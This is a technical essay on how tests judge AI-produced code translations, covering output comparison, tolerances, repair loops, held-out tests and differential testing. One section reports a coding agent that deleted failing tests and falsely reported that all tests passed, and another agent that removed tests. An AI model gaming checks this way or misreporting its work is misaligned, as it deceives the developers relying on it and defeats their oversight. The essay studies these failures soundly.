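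Tests that people have checked can also be wrong. For four Java projects, Ibrahimzada and colleagues ran ReCodeAgent's Python code on two translations of the same 1,181 tests. The code passed 1,153 of the tests ReCodeAgent had translated itself, but 1,078 of those the AlphaTrans team had validated. On the library Commons CSV, it failed 57 validated tests and none of ReCodeAgent's own. At least one of the 57 failures came from an error in the test, which gave a list to a method that takes two separate strings in the Java original. But the higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, because ReCodeAgent could revise both its code and its tests after a failure.

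Agreeing on the target program's names and types in advance prevents some of these mismatches. *Skeleton-Guided-Translation* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives every model the same C# skeleton, with all the Java project's classes and method signatures but only trivial method bodies. One translated test suite can then be used to test many models' translations. GPT-4o translated the tests, most of which did not compile until people fixed them. Building the 13-project benchmark took about 340 hours of work.

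Zhang and colleagues checked the translated tests by running the Java tests on a Java skeleton and the C# tests on a C# skeleton, and confirming that the same tests passed and failed. This works well for finding a translated test that has lost all its assertions, because it would pass on the skeleton where the original fails. It does little to find wrong expected values. If `fields` always returns nothing, a test that expects two strings fails, and so does one that expects four.

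### Three coding agents, from C++ to Rust

Planted bugs are a finer check than an empty program because each one changes a single detail. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* uses them to compare original and translated test suites. The researchers translated 50 C++ projects of up to 10,000 lines, 43 of them under 5,000, to Rust. They then gave each agent the C++ project, its tests and the Rust code, and asked it to translate the tests. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 and Cursor with Grok 4.6. The results are averages over three runs. Another language model listed the edge cases, which are unusual inputs that a good suite should try.

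| Average over projects | Original C++ tests | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score (%) | 55.9 | 51.4 | 48.9 | 51.3 |
| Edge cases covered (%) | 34.0 | 29.7 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Line coverage (%) | 74.7 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 63.8 |

The average mutation score, the share of planted bugs that the tests catch, fell by only 4.5 to 7 points. Some of that drop may not be due to the test translation, because the original tests were scored on bugs planted in C++ code and the translated tests on bugs planted in Rust code.

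Results varied widely between projects, which the averages don't show. The translated suites covered fewer edge cases than the originals 58% of the time and caught fewer planted bugs in 55% of projects. With 50 projects, 55% is too close to half to show that translation usually makes a suite worse at catching bugs. The size of the losses is more worrying, since in the worst case the mutation score fell by nearly 70% with all three agents. Translated suites that beat their originals on other projects offset this in the average, but that doesn't help someone with only one project to translate.

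The instructions also limit what we can learn from the study about checking a translation. The agents could skip any test that was impossible to translate because the Rust code behaved differently from the C++, and were told to stop once the whole suite passed. This makes sense for a team that already trusts its Rust code, but the skipped tests matter most when a team wants to know whether the code is right. Under the same instructions, an agent that translated `testFields` for the wrong Python function could leave out the second assertion, and the error would go unnoticed.

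A high mutation score would not reveal this, because it measures how well the tests detect changes to the translation, which may already contain errors. When the agents wrote new tests from the Rust code alone, those suites nearly always caught more planted bugs than the translated suites did. But a test whose expected values come from running the Rust code will pass even where that code behaves differently from the C++.

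## What the comparison of outputs leaves out

Even with a revealing input and the right expected output, a test can accept a wrong translation if the harness compares too little. This Python function returns the highest score in a list:

```python
def best(scores):
    scores.sort()
    return scores[-1]
```

A model might translate it into Java like this:

```java
static int best(List<Integer> scores) {
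    return Collections.max(scores);
}
```

For the scores 4, 9 and 2, both functions return 9. The Python function also sorts the caller's list, while the Java function leaves it unchanged. If the caller prints the list afterwards, the two programs print different output, so the translation is wrong. A test that compares only return values will pass the translation, no matter how many lists are tested.

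### What there is to compare

A program can affect its surroundings in at least seven ways.

| Output | Example of a wrong translation |
|---|---|
| Return value | Returns 0 instead of −1 when a name is missing |
| Printed output | Leaves out the last line |
| Exit code | Stops because of an error but exits with 0, the code for success |
| Error output | Sends a warning to the printed output instead |
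| Files written | Creates the right file but leaves it empty |
| Changes to arguments | Leaves the caller's list unsorted |
| Callbacks | Passes the wrong value to a function that the caller supplied |

Contest benchmarks compare printed text, and most function benchmarks compare return values. These checks are enough for programs that only print text or return values. For larger software, Hassnain compared return values, printed output, exit codes, error output, written files and the sequence of callbacks, but did not count a difference as a defect if it appeared only in the error output.

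A comparison of outputs can easily overlook callbacks. The C library libcsv calls a user-supplied function for each field it reads. With one option switched on, libcsv passes that function a null pointer for the empty field in `a,,b` but not for the one in `a,"",b`. A Rust translation produced by RustAssure lost this distinction. RustAssure's per-function check replaces callback calls with stand-ins, so it could not have revealed the error.

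### How strict to be

Python evaluates `0.1 + 0.2` as 0.30000000000000004, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum. Requiring exact equality would therefore reject many good translations of numerical code. For functions from four of the systems, Hassnain accepts a small difference. The rule amounts to treating the results x and y as equal if

|x − y| ≤ 10⁻⁶ · max(1, |x|).

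The 1 in this formula matters near zero. For example, `0.1 + 0.2 - 0.3` gives about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ instead of 0. A purely relative tolerance would reject this result, because it allows no error when the expected value is zero.

The same rule is too loose for some programs. It treats a probability of 3 in 10 million as equal to zero, and it allows an error of up to 20 dollars in a balance of 20 million. The 0.1% tolerance in the corrected TransCoder tests would allow an error of 20,000 dollars in the same balance. The right tolerance depends on what the number means, so a single setting for a whole benchmark will be wrong for some of its programs.

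Undefined results such as 0/0 need their own comparison rule. Most languages represent them as NaN ("not a number"), which is not equal even to itself, so a plain comparison fails when both programs return it. The printed forms also differ, since Rust prints `NaN` and C usually prints `nan` or `-nan`. Hassnain counts this difference in printing as a defect. That seems harsh if a person reads the output, but a script that searches for `nan` would stop working.

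Text comparison can fail almost everything. The system RustMap translated 124 small C programs from the website Rosetta Code, and its released check compares the complete logs of the two versions. The logs differ for every program. Hassnain ignored differences in whitespace, capital letters and the precision of decimals, and was left with 13 defective programs among the 93 that build in both languages. (Six others carry out a different task from the C, and Hassnain set them aside.)

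Each of these allowances can hide an error in some other program. If a harness removes all spaces, `1 23` and `12 3` become the same. If it ignores case, a translation of a program that converts text to capitals can return its input unchanged and pass. Sorting the lines before comparing them makes sense for a program that prints a set in no particular order, but it would let a translation of a sorting program pass without sorting anything.

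### Three checks that saw too little

In three of Hassnain's cases, a system's own check ran an input that triggers the defect but accepted the translation, because it compared only part of the result.

SACTOR, a system that translates C into Rust, accepts a translation if the original project's tests pass. In its version of the poker program Holdem-Odds, one helper function returns `true` for every card. The project's test detects the problem and prints a failure message, but then exits with 0, and SACTOR reads only the exit code. It is easy to write such a test by accident, as in this made-up shell script:

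```sh
./program > output.txt
diff output.txt expected.txt || echo "FAILED"
```

If the files differ, the script prints `FAILED` but still exits with code 0, because the last command it ran, `echo`, succeeded. Running the harness once on a deliberately broken program would reveal the mistake.

In the second case, RustMap translated the file compressor bzip2. RustMap's check decompresses the translation's output and compares the result with the original file, which is sensible because two compressors can produce different files that both decompress correctly. But the check first runs the output through `bzip2recover`, a tool that salvages intact blocks from damaged files. Every file the translation produces begins with 5,000 zero bytes, and the ordinary bzip2 program cannot decompress it, so a user would have to repair each file before opening it. The check passed on RustMap's own test files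 because the recovery tool gets past the zeros.

The third translation, produced by the C2SaferRust system, is a version of `head`, the command that prints the beginning of a file. It sometimes drops the last part of its input, and it loses 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test. That test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a Linux file where every write fails as if the disk were full, to see whether `head` reports the error. The test checks only the exit status and the error message, which is enough for that purpose but provides no evidence that `head` prints the right text.

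Partial comparison was a minor cause of false passes in Hassnain's study. The systems' checks accepted 86 defective translations, and for 81 of them they never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. But those 81 cases don't show whether the comparison would have caught the defect if the checks had used such an input.

### Speed and memory use

Even a perfect comparison of outputs leaves out how a program produces them. Two large ports from 2026 show how much this can matter.

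pgrust is a port of the PostgreSQL database from C to Rust by Michael Malis and Jason Seibel, who used AI coding agents for most of the work. pgrust's *Postgres in Rust* describes several attempts, two of which passed PostgreSQL's whole regression suite.

| | Rule-based translation with C2Rust | Rewritten version, published in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | 100% | 100% |
| Speed compared with PostgreSQL | Similar | About 8 times slower |
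| Size | 5.3 million lines | 1.8 million lines |
| Style | Unsafe Rust that resembles C | Idiomatic Rust |
| Existing PostgreSQL extensions | Compatible | Generally not compatible |

A success rate would not distinguish between these two programs. According to pgrust's *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics*, the later version 0.2 was ten times faster than the previous version and 30% faster than PostgreSQL on benchmarks of ordinary transactions.

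Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript, moved from Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated about 535,000 lines of Zig. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model that translated the code, so this is the project's own account. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they worked on either version without translation.

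In this case, the new version uses less memory. When one process bundled the same project 2,000 times, the last Zig release ended up using 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB. A test that bundles the project once and compares the output is unlikely to reveal a leak of 3 MB. The team also tracked down leaks after the port, so the change of language doesn't account for the whole improvement.

The Rust version also handled 3 to 5% more web requests per second. Sumner attributes the gain to a compiler technique that optimises Rust and C++ code together, but Vonng reports in *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* that Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, argued that Zig supports this technique too. The benchmark can show that one build is faster than another, but not that Rust is faster than Zig.

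Memory use sometimes affects outputs. One of Bun's tests gives a parser 25,000 nested tables and passes only if this causes an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack space (the memory that holds unfinished function calls). The Rust version needs less stack space and parsed the whole input, so it failed the test despite improving on the original.

### Memory safety

Bun's port passed its full test suite on all six platforms before the team merged it on 14 May. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million assertions. A week later, Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay. In July, Sumner put the number at about 13,000, covering 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5% of the code (Sumner rounds this up to 4%).

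An unsafe block is not necessarily a bug, so these numbers may seem more alarming than they are. About 19% of all published Rust packages use the `unsafe` keyword, according to the Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild*. Most uses are calls into code in other languages, and Bun relies heavily on C and C++ libraries. Zig has no `unsafe` keyword, so the original code has no equivalent count to compare with.

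Unsound functions are a more serious problem. The documentation of Miri, a tool from the Rust project, defines code as sound if no safe code that calls it can cause undefined behaviour. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) reports that Bun's `PathString::init` was unsound by this definition. The function kept a reference to text but discarded information about how long the text would stay in memory. A caller could free the text and then read it, and the compiler would not report an error.

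Output tests are poorly suited to finding this. If no existing caller frees the text too early, every output is right. Even if one does, the old bytes often remain in memory for a while, so the program may still read what it expects. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which makes its callers responsible for using it properly. This also adds unsafe blocks, so their number can go up while the code gets safer.

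Miri can find such errors by running Rust code and checking each memory access. Bun added it for selected components three days after the merge. The same change fixed undefined behaviour in one of Bun's data structures (*Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB*, 2026). Miri checks only the code it runs, so it cannot guarantee soundness for every possible caller. It also doesn't support networking, which is a large part of what Bun does.

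Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed, and one shows how safer code can look worse. The Zig code contained an off-by-one error in a list of file names. A mistake in the port reduced the list's capacity from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which real projects exceeded, and this exposed the old error. The Rust version stopped with an error message, whereas on macOS and Linux the Zig version would have written past the end of an array without warning.

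Another regression appeared only in release builds. Zig evaluates the argument of `assert` in every build, but Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a call that updates a web page while a developer edits it, so that feature broke. A comparison of outputs therefore has to use the build that users will get.

### Concurrency and durability

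Some database guarantees can be observed only when several users are active or something goes wrong. pgrust matched PostgreSQL's expected output on more than 46,000 queries, and Vonng's inspection suggests that the result is genuine. He had Claude compare 18 of the test files with the official ones, and all were identical. But the public test runner executes about 230 test programs one after another, whereas PostgreSQL's own runner has around 20 sessions running at once.

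Suppose two sessions each withdraw 10 from an account that holds 100. Each session reads the balance and then writes a new one, so there are four steps and six possible orders. In two of them, one session finishes before the other starts, and the balance ends at 80. In the other four, both sessions read 100 and both write 90, so one withdrawal is lost. A database has to prevent this, for example by making the second session wait. A test runner that executes sessions one at a time produces only the two harmless orders, so a port with no protection would pass. With ten steps per session instead of two, there are 184,756 possible orders.

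PostgreSQL has a separate set of isolation tests that run sessions in chosen orders. pgrust's developers say it passes these too. Vonng found that the default test command leaves them out and that running them requires a separate copy of PostgreSQL's source code. The developers' claim may well be true, but a user who reruns the published tests does not check it.

The runner also starts the server with the option `-F`, which turns off disk syncing, and the instructions in the pgrust repository use the same option. An operating system normally holds newly written data in memory for a while before writing it to disk. A durable database forces the data onto the disk before it confirms a transaction, so that a power cut can't erase it. With syncing off, a query right after the transaction still returns the new row from memory, so the output is the same unless the power is cut before the data reaches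 the disk.

Vonng points out that regression tests normally run with syncing turned off to save time. However, the original has decades of use as evidence of its durability, which a new port lacks. Jepsen (2026), which tests databases under failure, found that even an established database, MariaDB Galera Cluster, could lose confirmed transactions under its recommended settings because it did not write them to disk before confirming them.

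Testing durability means causing or simulating a crash and comparing the recovered data with what the database had confirmed. RocksDB's *Verifying crash-recovery with lost buffered writes* (2022) describes such tests for crashes that lose recent writes. The tests found cases where the database recovered with a gap in its data and did not detect it.

### Comparing the compiled code

The developers of the web browser Ladybird used a much stricter comparison when they translated part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part reads a script, builds a syntax tree and turns the tree into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that the rest of the engine executes. Kling required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical trees and bytecode (*Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, 2026). He directed coding agents through hundreds of small prompts, and the port took about two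 weeks. It caused no failures in 52,898 tests from test262, the standard JavaScript suite, or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests.

Comparing bytecode catches errors that comparing the scripts' printed output can miss. If the translated compiler turned `>` into `>=` in a JavaScript version of the earlier `postage` function, the two tests with weights of 10 and 30 would again pass on printed output. But the bytecode would differ whatever weights the tests used, because it contains the instructions for every case. If the bytecode is identical and the rest of the engine has not changed, the script will behave the same on all its inputs.

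This comparison still covers only the scripts that someone has compiled. Kling therefore also browsed the web with both versions running side by side and compared their output for every script on the pages he visited. A setting in the browser lets anyone repeat this (Ladybird, 2026). Neither comparison measures memory safety. Kling checked speed separately and found no slowdown on the project's benchmarks.

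A correct translation can fail the comparison of outputs, because a compiler may store a value in a different register (a numbered slot for intermediate results) without changing what the script does. To get identical bytecode, the Rust code copies the way the C++ version assigns registers, and Kling acknowledges that the result is not idiomatic Rust. The method works best for a component whose output depends only on the text it receives, since a web server or a database has no single output that captures everything it will do.

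pgrust's first attempt ran into a similar demand. It passed 96% of the regression tests and then stalled on those for the planner, which decides how to fetch the data for a query. PostgreSQL represents a simple filtered search as one step, while the port used three. Both plans can return the same rows. Malis nevertheless gave up on that version, reasoning that if the planner differed in this way, replication and backups probably had hidden differences too.

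### Correctness or a separate figure

A correct translation must preserve the source program's guarantees about concurrency and durability. It must behave like the source on every valid input, and a database's inputs include the timing of requests and the loss of power. If PostgreSQL keeps a confirmed row through a power cut and the translation loses it, the translation is incorrect.

Concurrent programs need a slightly different definition of correct translation, because the same requests can have several right results. If two people try to book the last seat on a flight, the one whose request arrives first gets it. Let P(t) and Q(t) be the sets of results that the source program and the translation can produce on input t. The translation is correct if Q(t) is contained in P(t) for every valid t. A test that accepts only a single recorded output is too strict, because it would reject the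 other legitimate outcome.

Speed and memory use are better reported separately from correctness. They are matters of degree, and any limit would be arbitrary, since a database that is eight times slower may be useless to a bank but fine for a student. Combining the measures would also hide trade-offs that users have to weigh. But slowness or a memory leak counts as an error when it changes what the program does, such as when a controller fails to respond within a fixed time or a leak eventually crashes a server.

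Memory safety is partly a matter of correctness and partly a matter of how easily the code can be changed later. A translation that reads freed memory on a valid input is incorrect, even if it happens to print the right answer. An unsound function that no caller misuses doesn't affect the program's current behavior, but it makes later changes riskier. Safety is also often the reason for choosing Rust. The pgrust developers already had a complete translation that passed every regression test and ran at about PostgreSQL's speed. They kept working on it because its millions of lines of unsafe code did not make the database any easier to extend.

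## When the same tests guide the translation and judge it

Many translation systems run the tests during translation, use each failure to revise the code, and stop when every test passes. If evaluators then use the same tests to judge the translation, a pass is much weaker evidence that the code works correctly on inputs outside the suite.

### The repair loop

This C function moves an hour forwards or backwards:

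```c
int shift_hour(int hour, int change) {
    return (hour + change) % 24;
}
```

Suppose there are two provided tests. The inputs 20 and 6 should give 2, and the inputs 3 and −5 should give −2, because C's remainder keeps the sign of the total. A model translates the function into Python with the same `%` operator, and a repair loop then works as follows:

1. The harness builds the translation and runs it on the tests. The first test passes, but the second returns 22 instead of −2.
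2. The system extracts the useful part of the failure. For a wrong output, this is the input with the expected and actual results. For a crash or a failed build, it is the error message and the line number.
3. A new prompt gives the model the faulty code and this information, and asks for a correction.
4. The harness runs the tests again. The loop ends when they all pass or when the system has used up its attempts.

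UniTrans, by Yang and colleagues, follows these steps but keeps the prompt short by including only the first failed test. *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) allows up to six attempts per C program and uses the same tests to decide whether to try again and whether the program counts as a success.

For `shift_hour`, the model might return this correction:

```python
def shift_hour(hour, change):
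    total = hour + change
    if total < 0:
        return total % 24 - 24
    return total % 24
```

Both tests now pass, but for a total of −24 the C function returns 0 and the new translation returns −24. The loop has greatly improved the code, reducing the wrong results from 23 of every 24 negative totals to one in 24. But it has also removed the test failure, which was the only sign of a bug.

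The earlier formula for the chance that n random tests miss a defect, (1 − p)ⁿ, assumes that the tests did not influence the translation. A loop that revises the translation until it passes the tests breaks this assumption, and those tests cannot detect any error that remains.

A made-up example shows the effect on the success rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 first translations are correct and that the tests catch 30 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 70 pass, of which 10 (14%) are wrong. A loop then revises the 30 failures until they all pass, but half of the revisions fit the tests without being correct. The success rate rises from 70% to 100%, while the share of correct translations rises only from 60% to 75%. Among accepted translations, the share that are wrong rises from 14% to 25%.

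The errors that survive may also be harder to notice. Yang and colleagues tracked 174 of GPT-3.5's failed translations through UniTrans, which puts a few tests in the translation prompt and then makes one round of repairs. This fixed 27 of the 38 syntax errors but only 5 of the 20 precision errors, such as using `/` for integer division, so precision errors rose from 11% to 18% of failures.

### Choosing candidates and filtering training data

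A system can also use tests to choose among several finished translations. Choosing among 25 candidates this way raised TransCoder's Java-to-Python success rate from 35.0% to 68.7%. Lachaux and colleagues note that the candidates often differ in small ways, such as a variable's type or `//` in place of `/`. Using a test with 3 and 4, the system would reject the `/` version of `compute_average` and choose the `//` version, which is still wrong when the sum is negative and odd.

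The more candidates are tested, the more likely it is that a wrong one will pass. If all 25 were wrong and each had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one would pass 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). Candidates from the same beam resemble one another, so the real risk is probably lower. Lachaux and colleagues suggest that users could create tests from the source function and use them to choose a candidate. The 68.7% score does not show how well this would work, because the same tests were used to choose the candidates and to score them.

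Tests can also decide which translations a model learns from. In *Leveraging Automated Unit Tests for Unsupervised Code Translation*, Rozière, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used EvoSuite to write tests for Java functions and kept only suites with a mutation score above 90%. This left 103,488 of 333,542 functions. They converted the tests to Python and C++, had existing models write 20 candidates for each function, and kept the first that passed. They then trained a new model, TransCoder-ST, on the resulting pairs of functions, and it could then produce more pairs for the next round.

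Filtering the training pairs with tests does not compromise the final score, because TransCoder-ST's success rate came from TransCoder's own tests, which were not used for filtering. The average success rate over six translation directions was 53.7% for the best earlier models, 61.6% after one round of training and 63.1% after two. It fell to 59.4% after a third round, although that round had 17% more training pairs that passed their tests.

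At least part of the fall consists of false failures, although it looks like a model learning to satisfy its training tests at the expense of correctness. Rozière and colleagues explain the fall with examples such as a Java factorial function that returns a 32-bit integer. Given 13, it overflows and returns 1,932,053,504, while the Python reference in TransCoder's test set returns the true factorial, 6,227,020,800. The model had learned to imitate Java's overflow with 32-bit integers in Python, and some of TransCoder's tests rejected the result. By the definition of equivalence, the rejected translation is better than one that returns the true factorial.

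Better tests produced better training data. In a smaller comparison, dropping the requirement that tests have a high mutation score lowered the average success rate from 60.1% to 58.7%.

### Six interpreters that passed every provided test

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, measured how well repaired translations work beyond the tests that guided them. Their system, Reboot, translated six interpreters (programs that run code written in another language) into Rust without unsafe blocks.

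Reboot first removes features from the C program one or a few at a time, until very little is left. The smallest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can only print fixed text. AI agents translate this version into Rust and then restore the features step by step. Each step has its own subset of the tests, and the agents normally have to pass every test in that subset before they continue. When they added regular expressions to mujs, successive attempts passed 122, 129, 143, 150 and finally all 168 tests.

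The provided tests came from the projects themselves, with additions where they covered too little of the code. They executed between 74% and 88% of the lines of C. Wang and colleagues also wrote validation tests that Reboot never saw, and ran them only after each translation was complete. The last column shows results for the same agents without feature reduction, when they translated the whole program at once.

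| Interpreter | Lines of C | Provided tests passed | Validation tests passed | Validation tests passed without feature reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 of 851 | 134 of 146 (91.8%) | 85.6% |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 of 279 | 160 of 203 (78.8%) | 71.9% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 of 134 | 99 of 126 (78.6%) | 67.5% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 of 187 | 163 of 218 (74.8%) | 65.6% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 of 154 | 139 of 200 (69.5%) | 49.0% |
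| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 of 83 | 125 of 203 (61.6%) | No finished translation |

If a translation must pass every test to count as a success, Reboot's success rate is 100% on the provided tests and 0% on the validation tests. Neither figure describes the translations well, because they passed about three-quarters of the validation tests across all six programs. That is useful progress, but not enough to replace the original interpreters.

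Scores on the provided tests also barely differed with and without feature reduction. Without it, the agents still passed every provided test on wren, awk and mujs, all but one on gnu-bc and all but two on picoc. But their translations scored 6 to 21 percentage points lower on the validation tests for every program.

mujs has a third set of tests, the Test262 suite, which Ladybird's developers also used. About 11,725 of its tests cover the version of JavaScript that mujs supports, and the C program passes 9,853 of them. Wang and colleagues ran those 9,853 tests on the Rust translations. They did the same for a variant of mujs in which they had restored 20 old security flaws.

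| Tests | mujs, Reboot | mujs, without feature reduction | Variant, Reboot | Variant, without feature reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provided (187) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validation (218) | 74.8% | 65.6% | 78.0% | 66.1% |
| Test262 (9,853) | 83.9% | 35.9% | 76.7% | 28.8% |

Two translations of mujs that both pass all the provided tests therefore differ by 48 points on Test262, where one fails 1,585 tests and the other 6,315. A single faulty feature can make many tests fail, so these may not be thousands of separate errors. For three of the results in the table, including both separate scores for mujs without feature reduction, the translation passed no tests until the researchers made small fixes to the test harness.

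The experiment has several limits, most of which Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They ran each translation only once because each took 28 to 90 hours and cost about $460 to $1,780. Results vary from run to run, perhaps by several points, since Reboot scored 7 points lower on Test262 but 3 points higher on the validation tests with the variant than with the almost identical original.

All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much stronger models have appeared since, and they might well pass more of the validation tests. They might also pass more of the provided tests at the first attempt, which would leave fewer failures to fix in the loop. The study doesn't show whether the gap between the pass rates on the two suites would shrink.

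One of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours per program on the validation tests. They wrote about ten small programs by hand, had a coding agent expand the set, and ran everything on the original C program to check the expected outputs. The researchers did this before looking at any translation, which reduces the risk of bias, but they don't claim the tests are comprehensive. The tests covered only 63% of pocketpy's lines, compared with 80% or more for most of the other programs.

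The gap between scores on the two suites also doesn't isolate the effect of the repair loop, because the validation tests use features that the provided tests may have left out. Even a system without access to either suite could score differently on the two. Measuring the loop's effect would require running both suites before and after the repairs and comparing the gains.

C2Rust, a rule-based translator, doesn't use the tests to translate. Its translations passed every provided test on four of the six interpreters, after the researchers had adjusted the builds and corrected some errors in its output. On awk, both C2Rust and Reboot passed all 279 tests. This result is stronger evidence of equivalence for C2Rust than for Reboot, because no one had kept revising C2Rust's translation until it passed those tests.

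### When the tests disappear

Some agents have also satisfied the test requirement without doing the translation. Nam's *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'* is a first-hand account of moving typia, a TypeScript library that generates code for checking data, to Go. The instructions were to keep the algorithms unchanged and continue until about 80,000 lines of tests passed.

After the first overnight run, the agent reported that all tests passed. Nam then looked at the changes and found that two-thirds of the core logic was missing. The agent had deleted the failing tests, and the test directory had shrunk by 70%. Nam got a working port on the fourth attempt, after switching to another model and translating one file by hand as an example, but doesn't know which change was responsible.

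This is one developer's account of one project, so it doesn't show how often such things happen, but typia isn't the only case. During the translation of mujs, one of Reboot's agents removed 21 tests it was supposed to update, and a person had to step in. A harness can guard against deletion by keeping its own copy of the tests and checking that all of them ran, but it would still accept a translation that works only on those tests.

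### Separate tests for repair and for the verdict

Tests are still useful for repair, because a failed test shows a specific detail of the source program that the model misread or overlooked. But developers need held-out tests to judge the finished translation, meaning tests the system never saw or ran while producing or repairing it. According to Hassnain, only six of 34 C-to-Rust systems have a reported held-out result.

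UniTrans, an early example, generates its own tests for the repair loop and uses the dataset's tests only for the final evaluation. On those held-out tests, GPT-3.5 averaged 85.96% without any help, 87.65% with three generated tests in the prompt, and 89.31% after one round of repair. Two more rounds added less than half a percentage point. Because the repair loop had no access to the held-out tests, these results are good evidence that feedback improves translations.

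The third round even lowered the score slightly from Python to C++. This could not have happened if the dataset's tests had caught every error, because UniTrans repairs only translations that fail one of its generated tests, and those would already have counted as failures. Yang and colleagues examined the affected programs and found false passes, with errors that the generated tests had caught but the dataset's tests had missed. UniTrans tried to fix these programs but made them worse, and they then failed the dataset's tests too.

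In BabelCoder, Rabbi and colleagues separate the two kinds of tests in the same way. The system generates ten new tests in every repair cycle, so a correction that fits only the previous ten inputs may fail on the next ten. The table compares BabelCoder's average success on these generated tests with its success on the benchmark's tests, which were not used in the repairs.

| Benchmark | Translation directions | Benchmark tests per program | Success on generated tests (%) | Success on benchmark tests (%) |
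|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVATAR | 8 | About 20 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| CodeNet | 20 | 1 | 91.4 | 96.0 |
| EvalPlus | 1 | 16 | 93.3 | 91.5 |

On AVATAR and EvalPlus, the held-out score is 2 to 3 points lower, a much smaller gap than those for Reboot. These programs are short, and the new batches may also have helped. On CodeNet, the held-out score is almost 5 points higher, because a single test is easier to pass than ten. The benchmark tests gave the higher score only on CodeNet. The generated tests gave the higher score in all nine other directions, although Rabbi and colleagues write that results on the benchmark tests are consistently better.

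Held-out tests lose some of their value if researchers also use them to choose among candidate translations. In one experiment, Rabbi and colleagues built BabelCoder in seven stages and ran each on EvalPlus, counting a program as solved if that stage or any earlier one had solved it. This amounts to using the held-out tests to choose among the stages' outputs. By this count, adding test-driven repair raised the success rate from 79.88% to 85.37%, which they present as the largest contribution of any component. On its own, the stage with repair scored 81.71%, a gain of three programs out of 164. The problem hardly affects the result for the complete system, which averaged 90.58% over five separate runs, compared with 91.46% in the main results.

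### Held-out tests that resemble the provided ones

A simple way to get held-out tests is to set aside part of an existing suite. Suppose a suite for `shift_hour` has 20 tests, one of which has a total of −24. If someone holds out five tests at random, there is a one-in-four chance that this test is among them and reveals the error in the repaired version. If it isn't held out, the loop will run it and probably fix the error. But if none of the 20 tests has a total of −24 or another negative multiple of 24, the suite won't reveal the error however it is divided.

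A random split of the tests therefore shows how well a translation does on more tests of the same kind. It can reveal that a system has fitted its code to particular test cases, but not that the whole suite lacks negative numbers, long strings or simultaneous users. The held-out tests also keep any mistakes in the suite's expected outputs and miss anything the harness doesn't compare.

New tests help only as far as they differ from the old ones. In the mujs results, the validation tests and Test262 were both new to the system, but the validation tests showed a difference of 9 points between the two translations, while Test262 showed a difference of 48. Wang and colleagues suspect that their validation tests were easier, since they wrote them fairly quickly, while Test262 is a comprehensive suite. Tests from a language model may have a similar weakness. BabelCoder uses GPT-4o both to translate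 a program and to write test inputs for it, so a special case that the model misses in the translation could easily be missing from the inputs too.

*SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents 30 programs to write from descriptions, ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests deliberately combine features as a user would. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of how much agents try to pass the visible tests instead of doing the task. Some of the gap may be honest error, because a programmer who had never seen any tests would also find combinations harder than single features.

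The six interpreters show a similar pattern. In a straight-line fit to their results, the gap grows by about 29 points for every tenfold increase in lines of C. With so few programs, the close match is largely luck. The gaps for wren and picoc are 8 and 31 points, though the two programs are almost the same size. Still, the largest program, pocketpy, also has the widest gap. If size matters this much, held-out results from short contest programs will overstate how well translation works on the large systems that companies most want to translate.

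## Running accepted translations against the original on new inputs

Writing held-out tests by hand is slow, but if the source program still runs, a script can generate thousands of new inputs, run the original and the translation on each one, and compare the outputs. This is differential testing, with the source program as the oracle. Other methods reason about many inputs at once, and a proof can cover all possible inputs.

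This C function adds the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```c
unsigned sum_to(unsigned n) {
    unsigned s = 0;
    while (n > 0) {
        s += n;
        n--;
    }
    return s;
}
```

A model might replace the loop with the usual formula:

```rust
fn sum_to(n: u32) -> u32 {
    n * (n + 1) / 2
}
```

The two functions agree up to n = 65,535. At 65,536, the correct sum of 2,147,516,416 still fits in 32 bits, but the product n(n + 1) does not. A Rust debug build stops with an error, and a release build returns 32,768. Unsigned arithmetic in C wraps around, so the source program has a defined result for every n, and the translation is wrong because it doesn't always match that result.

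### Differential testing and fuzzing

Random numbers from the full 32-bit range would expose this error almost immediately, because the formula is safe for only one in 65,536 of them, but numbers up to 1,000 would never expose it.

A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, often by changing earlier inputs and keeping the changes that make the program execute new code. The debugging tool tHinter, from *Guided Debugging of Auto-Translated Code Using Differential Testing*, runs a fuzzer until its inputs cover 90% of the translation's lines or one minute has passed. It then discards inputs with punctuation or unusual characters, since the program may not be meant to handle them. This prevents false alarms, but tHinter then can't find mistakes that appear only when the input contains a comma.

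tHinter measures coverage in the translation, which causes another problem. If the model left out a special case, the translation has no line for it, so nothing steers the fuzzer towards the inputs that need it. Measuring coverage in the source program as well would help.

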